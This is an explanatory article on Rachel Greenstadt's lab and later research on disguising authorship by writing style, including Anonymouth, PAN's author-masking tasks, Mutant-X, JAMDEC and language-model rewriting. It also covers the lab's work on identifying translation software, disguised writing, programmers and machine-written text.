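# Rachel Greenstadt's influence on research into disguising authorship and identifying machine-written text

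## What did Greenstadt's lab show about disguising one's writing style?

Rachel Greenstadt is a professor of computer science at New York University who works on security, privacy and machine learning. After a doctorate at Harvard, she founded the Privacy, Security and Automation Lab (PSAL) at Drexel University in Philadelphia in 2008, according to the Computing Research Association. She was an associate professor at Drexel before she moved to NYU's Tandon School of Engineering. From 2009, her lab studied whether software that recognises authors by their writing style still works when they try to disguise it.

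Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, usually to work out who wrote a text. Analysts mostly count features that writers hardly notice, such as sentence length or how often "the" and "of" occur. In authorship attribution, the analyst compares an unsigned text with the known writing of a set of candidates and picks the closest match. The set is closed if the analyst knows that it includes the true author, and open if the author may be someone else. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts, or a text and a set of known writings, have the same author. A standard example of attribution is the Federalist Papers, 85 anonymous essays from the late eighteenth century. Scholars long disputed who wrote twelve of them, and most stylometric studies point to James Madison.

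A modern whistleblower might write with a classifier in mind. Authorship obfuscation means changing a text's style, but not its meaning, so that nobody can link it to its author. Imitation means writing in another person's style so that an analyst attributes the text to that person, who may then be blamed for it. Round-trip translation, which takes little effort, uses a machine to translate a text into one or more other languages and back. Adversarial stylometry is the study of such deception and of how well stylometry withstands it. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that Greenstadt and her colleagues introduced the term.

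### The writer as an opponent

In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt credit two earlier studies. In 2000, Josyula Rao and Pankaj Rohatgi studied how stylometry affects pseudonyms and concluded that 6,500 words are enough to identify an author. In 2006, Gary Kacmarcik and Michael Gamon calculated that 14 changes per thousand words would shift the attribution of the disputed Federalist Papers from James Madison to Alexander Hamilton. But they edited the word counts that a program had extracted from the essays, not the essays themselves, so they did not show whether a person could write readable sentences with those counts. Brennan and colleagues describe their own work as the first to test several stylometric methods on documents people had written to defeat stylometry.

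In the lab's threat model, Alice works for a company that designs widgets and publishes an anonymous letter about harassment and unpaid overtime there, taking care to hide her network address. Her employer, Bob, can tell from the details that the author is on his staff of about a hundred. He collects 6,500 words of each employee's writing from old reports and emails and runs an attribution program. Brennan and colleagues estimated that a good program could identify Alice with over 90% probability. Earlier research had mostly treated the writer as passive, whereas the lab assumed that Alice knows someone may study her style and writes accordingly.

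Alice has no training in linguistics and no access to Bob's program, so she cannot check whether her disguise works. Bob does not suspect a disguise. In the experiments, the researchers trained every classifier on ordinary writing only. An analyst who looks for signs of deception is a stronger opponent, and the lab studied that case separately. The worry behind the story had some basis in fact. Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a former WikiLeaks spokesman, attended a talk on adversarial stylometry at a hacker congress and later wrote that a program like Bob's would have revealed that the same two people had written all of the organisation's press releases, summaries and letters.

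### Two experiments with amateur writers

*Practical Attacks Against Authorship Recognition Techniques* (Brennan and Greenstadt, 2009) reported a first trial with volunteers recruited from Drexel classes and the researchers' own acquaintances. The paper gives the number of participants as 15, but the released collection, the Brennan-Greenstadt corpus, contains writing by 12. Volunteers each supplied about 5,000 words of formal prose they had already written, then wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. In the first, they described their neighbourhood while trying to hide their personal style. For the second, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and narrated their own day in the third person, imitating McCarthy's style. The disguised passage always came first because the researchers feared that volunteers who had just read McCarthy would imitate him in both passages.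 The deceptive writing took about 30 to 40 minutes.

The researchers then tested three attribution methods on groups of two to five candidate authors. On ordinary writing, the methods averaged 95%, 78.5% and about 92% accuracy. On the disguised passages, they did about as well as random guessing. On the imitations, each method averaged below 5% accuracy and attributed between 68% and 91% of the passages to McCarthy.

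Patrick Juola of Duquesne University and Darren Vescovi soon tested how far this depended on the choice of methods. They ran the methods of JGAAP, a Java program for authorship attribution, on the same small corpus. In *Analyzing Stylometric Approaches to Author Obfuscation*, they concluded that many of the more robust and accurate methods remain effective against active deception. So the first study had shown that some respectable methods fail against amateurs, but not that stylometry as a whole does.

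The 2012 experiment was larger and used a stronger classifier. Brennan and colleagues recruited writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered three dollars plus a two-dollar bonus for following the quality guidelines. They received 100 submissions, and the 45 that met the requirements make up the Extended Brennan-Greenstadt corpus. Writers now had to submit more existing writing, at least 6,500 words, and it had to be "scholarly" with few quotations. The neighbourhood description became part of an imaginary college application, and the McCarthy task did not change.

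### From a passage to 557 numbers

Greenstadt's lab tested three classifiers in 2012. One was a neural network that used nine coarse measures, including sentence length, syllables per word and readability scores. Another was based on choices between synonyms. For every word that an unsigned text shares with a candidate's known writing, this method multiplies the number of shared uses by the number of synonyms the word has in a lexical database. It then adds up the results for each candidate and picks the one with the highest total. The idea is that "verdant" is better evidence of who wrote a text than a word with no synonyms, because the writer could have used "green" instead.

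The third classifier, which matters most for what came later, was a support vector machine using a feature set the lab called Writeprints-Static. The original Writeprints method, by Ahmed Abbasi and Hsinchun Chen, builds a separate feature set for each author from tens of thousands of possible features, which takes a lot of computation. The lab instead used a fixed list of 557 features. Of these, 403 are the frequencies of function words, the small grammatical words that reveal little about a text's subject. Another 22 are the frequencies of parts of speech, and eight concern punctuation. The rest are counts of letters, digits, special characters and common sequences of two or three characters, and a few measures of word length and of how many words occur only once or twice.

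Each passage thus becomes a list of 557 numbers, or a point in a space of 557 dimensions. A support vector machine computes the boundary that leaves the widest gap between one author's points and another's. The lab used a polynomial kernel, a mathematical device that lets the boundary curve, so that combinations of features can count as well as single ones. An unsigned passage goes to the author on whose side of the boundaries it falls. On the 12-author corpus this cheaper method did about as well as full Writeprints. The lab put its feature extraction into JStylo, an open-source attribution tool that builds on JGAAP and that it released in 2011, as the code repository for PSAL's *JStylo-Anonymouth* records. (Anonymouth, the other half of the package, helps a writer to disguise a text.)

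Accuracy in such tests depends heavily on who the candidates are, because two people with odd habits are easy to tell apart. Brennan and colleagues therefore drew 1,000 random sets of candidates at each size from 5 to 40, in steps of five, and averaged the results. For ordinary writing, they used tenfold cross-validation. They divided the known passages into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been tested. For deceptive writing, they trained on all the candidates' ordinary passages and tested on the new essays.

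### What the disguises did to accuracy

On ordinary writing, the support vector machine was the most accurate of the three methods and was still above 80% with 40 candidates. The neural network's accuracy fell from 63% to 25% as the number of candidates grew. On the disguised essays, the neural network and the synonym method dropped to about chance, which is 20% with five candidates and 2.5% with 40.

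Brennan and colleagues wrote in their abstract that obfuscation reduces the techniques to the level of random guessing, and their conclusion extends this to "all methods". They were more careful in their results section, where they reported that the support vector machine stayed above chance on the disguised essays and called it the first true instance of a method that resists such writing. This difference matters because the support vector machine was also the best classifier on undisguised writing, so someone trying to identify an author would sensibly use it.

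Imitation hid the writers even better, and the accuracy of the support vector machine and the neural network fell below chance. To see whether the imitations could also frame McCarthy, the researchers added him to the candidates. The classifiers then attributed up to 67% of the passages to him, depending on the classifier. The support vector machine made that mistake about half as often as the other two.

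Participants said they had disguised their writing by "dumbing down", using shorter sentences and plainer words, and both kinds of deceptive essay did have shorter words and sentences than the same people's ordinary writing. But the ordinary writing was scholarly, while the new essays were about a neighbourhood and a day at home. Most people would write more simply about those subjects even with nothing to hide. Brennan and colleagues recognised this kind of effect in one case, attributing the extra personal pronouns in the imitations to the third-person task. It is also unclear how much of the overall fall in accuracy was due to disguise and how much to the change in subject and task.

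Machine translation looked less effective by comparison. Brennan and colleagues used Google Translate and Bing to translate the older 12-author corpus into German, Japanese, or German and then Japanese, and back into English. When Google translated the text through Japanese alone, a support vector machine's accuracy at identifying authors fell from 65.1% to 46%, but the synonym method's accuracy barely changed (84.5% before, 84.8% after). Translation mangled complicated sentences and left simple ones almost unchanged. Brennan and colleagues judged that it was not a reliable protection.

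That verdict was probably too harsh, or at least the comparison with the manual disguises was uneven. People who disguised their writing by hand wrote on a new subject. The translated passages began as ordinary writing, so they kept the subjects and much of the vocabulary of the text the researchers had used to train the classifiers. The support vector machine in this test also used the nine coarse measures, so the experiment does not show how well translation works against Writeprints-Static.

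### The missing control group

Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), none of whom had worked on the original study, re-examined it in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*. They first reran the 2012 analysis on the lab's own corpus, rebuilding 552 of the features with the help of JStylo's code. With 40 candidates, their support vector machine reached 82.1% accuracy on ordinary writing, nearly the same as the original figure. Its accuracy fell on the deceptive essays much as before, and imitation was again the more effective of the two disguises. These results support the lab's numbers but leave open what they measured.

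In cross-validation, the test passages resemble the training text in more than style. Writers return to their subjects, and because the lab had cut each submission into 500-word pieces, pieces of the same essay could land on both sides of the split. A classifier can use these similarities to identify the author. It loses them when the test moves to a new essay about a neighbourhood, whether or not the author is disguising their style. The drop in score from cross-validation to the disguised essay therefore reflects both the disguise and the loss of these similarities, and the two effects can't be separated without undisguised essays on the new subject.

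So in the spring of 2019 Wang and colleagues recruited new writers on Mechanical Turk, each of whom again supplied about 6,500 words of earlier prose. They set everyone the same neighbourhood essay and randomly assigned each person to write normally, to obfuscate, or to imitate McCarthy. This produced the Riddell-Juola corpus. The researchers also put the normal essays through Google Translate, which has used neural networks since 2016 instead of the statistical methods it used when the lab did its work. With ten candidates, where random guessing would be right 10% of the time, the support vector machine with Writeprints-Static performed as follows.

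| Essays | Writers | Accuracy | Drop from control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised (control) | 21 | 36.6% | – |
| Obfuscation | 27 | 14.0% | 22.6 |
| Imitation | 17 | 21.5% | 15.1 |
| Control essays via Japanese | 21 | 23.6% | 13.0 |
| Control essays via German | 21 | 26.5% | 10.1 |
| Control essays via German and Japanese | 21 | 28.9% | 7.7 |

The first row shows that people who made no attempt to hide were already hard to identify once they wrote about something new. The classifier's accuracy on this control was still 26.6 points above chance. Obfuscation removed 22.6 of those points, or about 85%, and imitation removed a little over half.

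How much of the original drop, then, came from the change of subject? The 2012 data cannot settle it, but one can make a rough estimate by borrowing the new control group. Suppose that accuracy on ordinary writing with ten candidates is 82%, the figure for forty candidates in the old corpus and so probably too low. The fall from there to 14.0% is 68 points. Some 45 of them, about two thirds, come between ordinary writing and the undisguised essay, before anyone has disguised anything. ("Subject" is shorthand here. The essays also differ from the earlier writing in genre, in date and in the circumstances of writing.)

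An earlier paper by the same three researchers, *A Call for Clarity in Contemporary Authorship Attribution Evaluation* (Riddell, Wang and Juola, 2021), reported starker results in the same direction. It used only function words and treated all 48 writers from the control and obfuscation groups as candidates. Two simple classifiers each scored 60% in cross-validation. On the control essays they scored 9.5% and 4.8% (two and one correct out of 21), and on the obfuscated essays both scored 7.4% (two out of 27). Accuracy on the control essays was already so low that disguise could hardly reduce it. Riddell and colleagues suspected that the Mechanical Turk workers, whose pay did not depend on time spent, had put little effort into hiding their style, and suggested treating the lab's obfuscated essays as ordinary essays on a fixed topic. The later analysis, which used more features, counts against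 going that far, because the instruction to obfuscate did make a difference between randomly assigned groups.

The replication also reversed the 2012 ranking of the two manual strategies, with obfuscation now beating imitation. Wang and colleagues suggest that people on Mechanical Turk vary in their skill at this, and that McCarthy may be easier to imitate in an account of a day than in a description of a neighbourhood. The second suggestion seems better, because the original design gave each strategy its own writing task, so a difference between the tasks would have looked like a difference between the strategies. But with 17 imitators in the new study, luck could also account for a good part of the reversal.

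Translation through Japanese disguised style nearly as well as imitation, and Wang and colleagues found that it seldom changed the meaning drastically. This is perhaps the cleanest comparison in the study, because it uses the same 21 essays before and after translation, so differences between groups of people can't affect the result. It does not show that neural translation hides style better than older translation software did, because the baseline and the features changed along with the software. Translation also left misspellings such as "optomistic" intact, and a habitual misspelling can identify a writer. A whistleblower who pastes a letter into an online translator also discloses it to a third party, so Wang and colleagues insist on software that runs offline.

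All of these percentages rest on few people. Like the lab, Wang and colleagues averaged over 1,000 random candidate sets, which reduces the effect of who happens to be chosen but adds no new writers. With 21 people in the control group, there are only 21 ways to choose a set of 20. Wang and colleagues report that every difference from the control is statistically significant, with the largest effect at 20 candidates, where accuracy was 30.2% for the control and 4.3% for obfuscation. At that size the sets overlap almost entirely, so their results barely vary, which inflates the standardised effect. In essays, the difference is about six correct attributions out of twenty for the control and about one for obfuscation.

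## How did the lab's work shape automatic obfuscation?

The volunteers in the lab's experiments had to guess which of their writing habits gave them away. The lab developed Anonymouth to try to identify those habits for them. The lab released it with JStylo at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference. In Drexel University's *Engineers release authorship software*, Greenstadt said that people who report abuses or voice unpopular opinions need to know whether stylometry may reveal who they are.

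### A program that coaches the writer

To use Anonymouth, a writer supplies a draft, some of their other writing, and a corpus of texts by other people. JStylo's code measures the features of all these texts, and a classifier estimates how closely the draft matches each author. Anonymouth then sets a target for each feature. As Le, Safavi-Naini and Galib explain in *Secure Obfuscation of Authoring Style* (2015), it sorts the authors' values for the feature into clusters and multiplies the number of values in each cluster by the difference between the cluster's average and the writer's usual value. The cluster with the highest product supplies the target, so the method favors large clusters far from the writer's usual value. If a writer averages 14 words per sentence, a cluster of six values around 20 scores 6 × 6 = 36 and a cluster of two around 29 scores 2 × 15 = 30, so Anonymouth recommends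 sentences of about 20 words.

The writer edits the draft towards the targets, choosing among words that Anonymouth suggests adding or removing. The program then measures the new version and reruns the attribution test. These steps repeat until the classifier no longer attributes the draft to the writer.

In a trial by McDonald, Afroz and Caliskan (2012), 80% of participants anonymised their documents, but only against a fixed corpus and a limited set of features. The disguise failed against larger feature sets, and participants found it hard to change text they had already written.

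Le and colleagues found a different weakness in Anonymouth, which calculates its targets from the corpus and the writer's earlier texts. If an employer like Bob has both, he can repeat the calculation for every member of staff and see whose targets the anonymous letter comes closest to. This works better the more closely Alice followed the program's advice. In a test with ten candidates, the attack put the true author on a shortlist of two in 14 of 32 cases (44%), compared with the 20% expected from a random shortlist. The attack assumes that Bob knows more than he does in the lab's scenario, where he does not suspect a disguise.

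Le and colleagues responded by adding randomness. In their system, the writer chooses a cluster, at random if they like, and the program picks a random target inside it, so an attacker cannot recalculate the target. A similar attack then put the author on the shortlist in only 3 of 20 cases. The system used the lab's Brennan-Greenstadt corpus as background texts and its nine coarse measures (Basic-9) as features. Participants needed 17 to 20 minutes to anonymise a 500-word document, and the classifier failed to identify the author of 19 of the 20 documents. But adjusting nine measures leaves much of a writer's style unchanged. One participant's anonymised paragraph still contains the phrase "the reasons are follows", an error that none of the nine measures would detect but that a colleague might well recognise.

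PSAL's *Anonymouth* is no longer reliable. The version in its repository, 0.5, requires Java 7. The developers list a fatal memory bug that they "absolutely MUST" fix and warn that they cannot guarantee anonymity. In September 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code change as July 2021. The first item on the developers' to-do list is to automate as much of the process as possible, a task that other researchers took on with their own software.

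### PAN's masking contest

PAN, a series of shared tasks on digital text forensics, ran an author-masking task each year from 2016 to 2018. Research teams submitted programs that had to rewrite a text, without human help, so that software could no longer link it to other texts by the same author. The organisers' survey of earlier work covered the lab's experiments, corpora and tools, but the lab's data and classifiers had no bearing on the scores. The organisers tested the programs on texts from PAN's 2013 to 2015 verification tasks, using 44 authorship verifiers that teams had submitted to those tasks.

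Potthast, Schremmer and colleagues define three tests for obfuscated text in *Overview of the Author Obfuscation Task at PAN 2018*: it is safe if nobody can still attribute it to its author, sound if it paraphrases the original, and sensible if it is well formed and inconspicuous. The lab had needed the last two tests less because its volunteers wrote new essays, so there was no original meaning to preserve, and people seldom write incoherent text by accident. A program that swaps words, however, can easily ruin both the meaning and the grammar.

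In 2016 and 2017 the organisers measured safety by "impact". They began with a verifier's recall, which is the share of same-author pairs that it recognises as such. When obfuscation lowers recall,

impact = (recall before − recall after) / recall before

and the organisers averaged this over all the verifiers. The best of the three systems in 2016 had an average impact of about 47%.

That average is hard to interpret. If a program lowers a good verifier's recall from 0.80 to 0.40, the impact is 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5. If it lowers a useless verifier's recall from 0.04 to 0.02, the impact is 0.02 / 0.04, also 0.5. The two results count equally, even though out of 100 same-author pairs, the program changed 40 of the good verifier's correct decisions and only two of the useless one's.

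In 2018 the organisers switched to points. For each correct "same author" decision that a program overturns, it earns

points = effectiveness × coverage × unambiguity

Effectiveness is max(0, 2 × accuracy − 1), so a verifier that only guesses scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Coverage reduces the weight of verifiers that make the same mistakes. If a verifier has three near-copies, each of the four counts for about a quarter, so a team can't raise its score by submitting many variants of a verifier that its program beats. Unambiguity is the weighted share of verifiers that judged the pair correctly before the rewriting. A program loses points whenever it turns a verifier's wrong answer into a right one.

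On a test with equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs, the useless verifier recognises 4% of the same-author pairs, so its accuracy cannot exceed 52% and its effectiveness cannot exceed 0.04. If the good verifier is right about 80% of both kinds of pair, its effectiveness is 0.60. Ignoring coverage and unambiguity, the program now scores 40 × 0.60 = 24 points for fooling the good verifier and at most 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 for fooling the useless one.

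The organisers rescored all seven systems from the three years to correct for a flaw in the old measure, and the ranking stayed the same. The safest system, submitted by Castro, Ortega and Muñoz in 2017, earned about 43% of the points that a perfect obfuscator would. *A Girl Has A Name* (2020) describes the system's simple rules. If a text has more contractions than full forms, the system expands all the contractions; otherwise, it contracts the full forms. It also cuts linking phrases and many remarks in parentheses, and replaces words with synonyms that do not already appear in the text.

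The system's texts were fairly readable but did not keep the original meaning. A human assessor graded them between 2 and 3 for sensibleness, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (fail), and judged their meaning "incorrect". *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022) gives a more favorable account, reporting that the system received some "passable" and even "correct" verdicts in the 2017 evaluation. The 2018 grades come from one reader and three sample texts, so this disagreement matters little. The least safe system, by Kocher and Savoy, produced the best text because it hardly changed anything, and Potthast and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet built a program that hid the author well without spoiling the text.

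### Automating the feedback

Most of PAN's programs applied their rules without checking whether a classifier could still recognise the author. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues, 2021) calls Anonymouth a seminal work because it did check, and groups it with later systems in which a program, not a person, acts on the classifier's output.

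A4NT does this by adversarial training, in which one neural network rewrites text while another tries to detect the original style, and each improves in response to the other. Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2024) report in *JAMDEC* that A4NT relies on knowing traits of the author such as age and gender, and might rewrite an adult's text in a teenager's tone. That is closer to imitation than to hiding one person among several candidates. A4NT also needs access to the inner workings of the attacker's classifier, whereas the lab's Alice could not even run Bob's program. Neither account links A4NT to the lab's corpus or features, so it is safest to treat it as parallel work.

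Mutant-X (2019) uses a genetic algorithm, which searches by mutation, recombination and selection. It makes many copies of the original document, replacing random words in each with words that occur in similar contexts. A classifier estimates how likely it is that the true author wrote each copy, and a second measure scores how close the copy is to the original. Mutant-X keeps the copies with the best combined score and changes them again. Occasionally it also cuts two copies at a random point and joins the start of each to the end of the other. By default it stops once the classifier picks the wrong author.

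One of Mutant-X's two versions uses the lab's Writeprints-Static features with a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among many decision trees. Mutant-X's developers also tested it on the lab's extended corpus, where its results were state of the art according to *Effective writing style imitation via combinatorial paraphrasing* (2019). Its threat model is more favorable to the writer, because it assumes unlimited queries to the attacker's classifier.

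Haroon and colleagues tested whether texts rewritten by Mutant-X would also evade a classifier that had not guided the rewriting, again on the extended corpus, in groups of five authors. When a support vector machine guided Mutant-X, 93.7% of the rewritten texts evaded that classifier, but only 1.6% evaded a random forest that used the same features. The random forest gave most weight to features such as the frequencies of the letter "a" and the digit "1", while the support vector machine gave most weight to words like "by" and "and". Mutant-X is rewarded only for evading the classifier that guides it, so its changes don't target the features that matter to the other. McDonald and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2012, when Anonymouth's disguises failed against larger feature sets.

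Haroon and colleagues therefore guided Mutant-X by the majority vote of an ensemble of ten support vector machines, each using only 30 randomly chosen features. They tested the results against eleven attackers, of which seven used Writeprints-Static, three came from JGAAP, and one used Basic-9. The third column below leaves out the attacker that matches the guide, because a real writer could not count on the two matching. METEOR measures overlap with the original text, where 1 is a perfect match.

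| Classifier guiding Mutant-X | Texts that fooled the attackers, average | Same, without the matching attacker | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 18.3% | 10.7% | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 21.7% | 21.1% | 0.42 |
| Ensemble | 38.0% | 34.6% | 0.36 |

The ensemble clearly guides obfuscation best, though the resulting texts are slightly less similar to the originals. An attacker with an unfamiliar classifier would still identify the author of about two texts in three, which is poor protection for Alice, who gets only one attempt.

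### Generating new sentences

Word-by-word replacement also produces strange English. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, Mutant-X changed "a short amount of time" to "a length quantity of time". Round-trip translation did no better with the same passage, changing an ex with a grudge into an old man with a knife.

JAMDEC writes new sentences instead. It first extracts keywords that carry a sentence's content, such as the words that are hardest for a language model to predict. A language model, GPT2-XL, then generates many candidate sentences. The search favours candidates that contain the keywords (the "constrained decoding") and differ from one another. Finally, JAMDEC discards candidates that fail either a grammar test or a test of whether they agree with the original's meaning. GPT2-XL is small enough for people to run themselves, so a writer need not send a confidential letter to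 a company's server. JAMDEC also needs no access to the attacker's classifier, so its user is again in Alice's position.

Twelve years after the 2012 study, Fisher and colleagues tested JAMDEC on passages from the lab's extended corpus and on blogs. One of their two attackers was an ensemble that used Writeprints-Static features. They also say the lab's pairing of a support vector machine with those features inspired Mutant-X.

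With ten authors from the lab's corpus, JAMDEC reduced the ensemble's accuracy by 44 percentage points. Against the other attacker, a neural language model trained to tell the authors apart, accuracy rose by three points. The test had only 49 texts, so that rise amounts to one or two of them, but there is no sign of protection. JAMDEC still got the best overall scores against this attacker because the overall score is a simple average of concealment, preservation of meaning and grammar, so a system can score well by writing grammatical text that keeps the meaning without concealing the author. PAN's organisers had kept the three measures separate, and this result is a good reason to do so.

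### Rewriting with language models in 2026

All of these systems are now of historical interest. Current chatbots can rephrase a whole letter in fluent English on request, but it is still unclear how much of the author's style remains in the result. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) studied this question with two small open models. The model first uses five samples of an author's writing to describe their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. It then rewrites each text with instructions to suppress those traits and keep the meaning.

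The researchers trained attribution classifiers on the original texts and ran them on the rewritten ones. They report F1, a score out of 100 that combines how many of an author's texts a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that author. When the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rewrote the texts, F1 fell from 66.45 to 26.02 on posts by ten bloggers and from 76.78 to 20.76 on Google reviews by nine people in Illinois. The other model, MiniCPM3, stayed closer to the bloggers' original wording and hid them much less well, with an F1 of 49.46.

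Khan and colleagues place their method among other recent attempts to change style deliberately. StyleRemix applies fine-grained style transformations, and ALISON ranks the phrases most typical of an author and replaces them. On the blogs, ALISON hid the authors nearly as well as Khan's method, with an F1 of 29.53, but its text was far less natural. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 368, compared with 41 for the original posts and 42 for the Llama rewrites.

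The style description seems to contribute less than expected. When the researchers asked the model for a neutral style without describing the author, F1 on the blogs was 24.10, slightly better than with the description, though the rewriting lost somewhat more content. On the reviews, a description of sentence length alone worked as well as the full one. Most of the protection apparently comes from having the model rewrite the text in a style that isn't the author's, which any chatbot user can ask for.

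An attacker who expects the text to have been rewritten does better. When Khan and colleagues retrained the review classifier on anonymised text, its F1 rose to 35, still less than half the original figure.

None of these tests used the lab's corpus or features. The method shares two of the lab's assumptions, that the writer has no access to the attacker's classifier and that the attacker, at least in the main test, has studied only undisguised writing. But both assumptions are now common in the field, so sharing them isn't evidence that anyone borrowed them from Greenstadt.

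Using blogs and reviews also makes it hard to separate style from subject, a problem the lab had met in its own experiments. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that a fall in F1 can reflect lost content as well as hidden style. In one of their examples, a blogger mentions reading an article on "human stupidity", which the rewritten version describes as a piece about "human behavior patterns".

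## What did the lab and its students contribute to identifying machine-written text?

Software that rewrites a text leaves patterns that can sometimes show an analyst that a machine processed the text, and which machine it was. Greenstadt's lab began studying this problem through machine translation, ten years before ChatGPT.

### Telling Google from Bing

In *Translate once, translate twice, translate thrice and attribute*, Caliskan and Greenstadt (2012) used the ordinary writing from the smaller Brennan-Greenstadt corpus, which came to 126 passages of about 500 words by 13 people. They translated every passage with both Google and Bing, into German and back, into Japanese and back, and through both languages in turn. They then measured the results with JStylo and trained a support vector machine to tell Google's translations from Bing's.

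The classifier correctly identified whether Google or Bing had translated a passage 90.9% of the time for German and 98.8% for Japanese, compared with 50% for guessing. Every passage existed in both a Google and a Bing version, so the classifier could not identify the translator from the subject matter, which makes the result easier to trust than the lab's experiments on disguise. The most useful features were individual words, common three-letter sequences and function words. The same features also distinguished three translators (Google, Language Weaver and Systran) with over 92% accuracy on French and Dutch texts translated once into English.

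The original author could also be identified. A classifier trained on the 13 people's untranslated writing attributed 91.5% of the translations correctly, compared with 97.6% of the originals. Passing a text through both languages made the translator easier to identify and the author harder, but author attribution was still 77.8% accurate for Bing and 87.3% for Google.

The figures for authors may be too high. Caliskan and Greenstadt do not describe removing a passage's original from the training set before testing its translation. If they left it in, the classifier had already been trained on much of the same vocabulary. That would explain why Bing's Japanese translations scored 100%, better than untranslated text.

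Caliskan and Greenstadt credit Suresh and colleagues with a similar earlier study, which matched translated texts to translation tools in 2011. Caliskan and Greenstadt added the idea that a translated text has two authors, a person and a machine, and that one set of features can identify both.

### Recognising a disguise

In *Detecting Hoaxes, Frauds, and Deception in Writing Style Online* (2012), Afroz, Brennan and Greenstadt tried to detect disguised writing automatically, so that analysts would know when not to trust an ordinary attribution test. Their classifier does not use a list of candidate authors. It learns from many people's writing what ordinary, obfuscated and imitative passages look like, then sorts new passages into those three classes.

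They trained it on writing by 68 people, the 12 from the lab's first study and 56 from Mechanical Turk, using 707 features and a support vector machine. The abstract reports 96.6% accuracy, but that figure is an F-measure (F1) averaged over the three classes, and ordinary passages dominate it because they are by far the most common. The F-measure was 98% for ordinary writing, 89.5% for obfuscation and 85% for imitation. The average can hide poor results on the last two classes, as it did for the lab's nine coarse measures, which scored 89% overall but only 43% on obfuscation and 48% on imitation.

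As in the lab's attribution experiments, the change of subject and task makes the result harder to interpret. The best clues to obfuscation included "alot", "cuz" and "maybe", but the best clues to imitation included "he", "she" and "her", which may only reflect the third-person assignment. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising the writing exercise rather than the disguise. Afroz and colleagues raised this possibility, but noted that features unrelated to content worked as well as features based on common word sequences. This only partly answers the concern, because function words and pronouns also change with the kind of text.

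Tests on other writing support this doubt. The researchers collected 33 winning entries from contests for imitating Hemingway and Faulkner. A classifier trained and tested on that material recognised the imitations with an F-measure of 88.6%, but one trained on the lab's own corpus labelled only 57.1% of them as imitations.

The classifier did even worse on a real hoax. In 2010 Thomas MacMaster, an American man, began blogging as Amina Arraf, a gay woman in Damascus. The classifier flagged 14% of the blog's 142 posts as deceptive, which the researchers regarded as no better than its error rate. Ordinary attribution was more useful. It assigned 54% of the posts to MacMaster when the candidates were MacMaster, his wife and the Amina persona. The researchers suggest that an author with plenty of time can edit a deceptive text until it looks truthful, but keeping up a different style for a long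 time is hard.

Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, reviewed the wider research on deceptive writing and concluded that cues that work in one collection of texts fail on other subjects. They doubt that deception itself leaves any stylistic trace independent of content. The contest and hoax results fit that view, but obfuscation differs from lying, and a writer who adopts an unnatural style may leave traces that a liar does not.

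Automatic obfuscators make different mistakes from people. In 2012, Patrick Juola published his own detector of manual disguise, which compares texts by their three-character sequences. *A Girl Has A Name* tested his method and Afroz's on the output of Mutant-X and two of PAN's author-masking programs. It also introduced detectors based on "smoothness". A language model (BERT or GPT-2) estimates how likely each word is in its context, and a clumsy synonym gets a low estimate. A classifier then learns how the pattern of likelihoods differs between original and rewritten texts.

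The table gives F1 scores. "Successful" texts are those that had also fooled an attribution classifier.

| Rewritten texts | Best smoothness detector | Afroz's method | Juola's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab's extended corpus, all | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Lab's extended corpus, successful | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Blogs, all | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Blogs, successful | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

On the lab's corpus, the best detector found 40 of 47 rewritten texts and wrongly flagged none of the 268 originals. It was chosen from 160 versions for its results, so the first column somewhat overstates its performance. But half of the 160 versions averaged above 0.72, compared with about 0.61 for Afroz's method. The texts that hid their authors were also easier to detect, which is a problem for Alice because her employer might take an obviously doctored letter as a reason to look harder.

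The lab's influence is documented here, since the later researchers used its corpus and rebuilt its detector for comparison. The better method came from outside the lab and relies for its word likelihoods on code from GLTR, a tool that helps people spot text written by language models.

### Style in computer code

*De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015), by Caliskan, Greenstadt and five colleagues, showed that programmers can be identified by their coding style. The team studied solutions to Google Code Jam, a programming contest. They measured layout, such as spacing, and vocabulary, such as variable names. They also measured the abstract syntax tree, a diagram of how a program's instructions nest inside one another, which stays the same if someone only tidies the spacing. A random forest classifier picked the right programmer 94% of the time from 1,600 candidates and 98%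 of the time from 250.

Contestants solve set problems, so subject matter confounds the results much less than in the lab's essays. Contest code is also short and written by one person, unlike most commercial software. In 2018 Caliskan, Greenstadt and others extended the method to compiled programs, which keep little of the source code's layout or names, and reported 96% accuracy with 100 candidate programmers.

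Other researchers have since used code stylometry to detect code written by language models. In *Whodunit*, Idialu and colleagues (2024) distinguished GPT-4's solutions to programming problems from people's with an F1 score of 0.91. The score was 0.89 when they excluded features that are easy to fake, such as blank lines. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these scores are a poor guide to how well the method would detect code from current models.

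### Language models as candidate authors

Attributing prose to a language model works much as attributing it to a person does. Researchers collect human writing and the output of several models, preferably on the same subjects. They either measure features of each text or let a neural language model learn its own representation. A classifier learns to distinguish the classes and scores a new text against each. Grouping all the models into a single "machine" class produces a detector, which can identify machine-written text but not the model that wrote it. A closed-set classifier, which can choose only among the classes it was trained on, will attribute text from an unfamiliar model to a familiar one.

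TuringBench, which Adaku Uchendu and colleagues published in 2021, includes both tasks. It contains about 200,000 texts under 20 labels, one for people and 19 for text generators. Most of the generators date from the GPT-2 era, so the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest.

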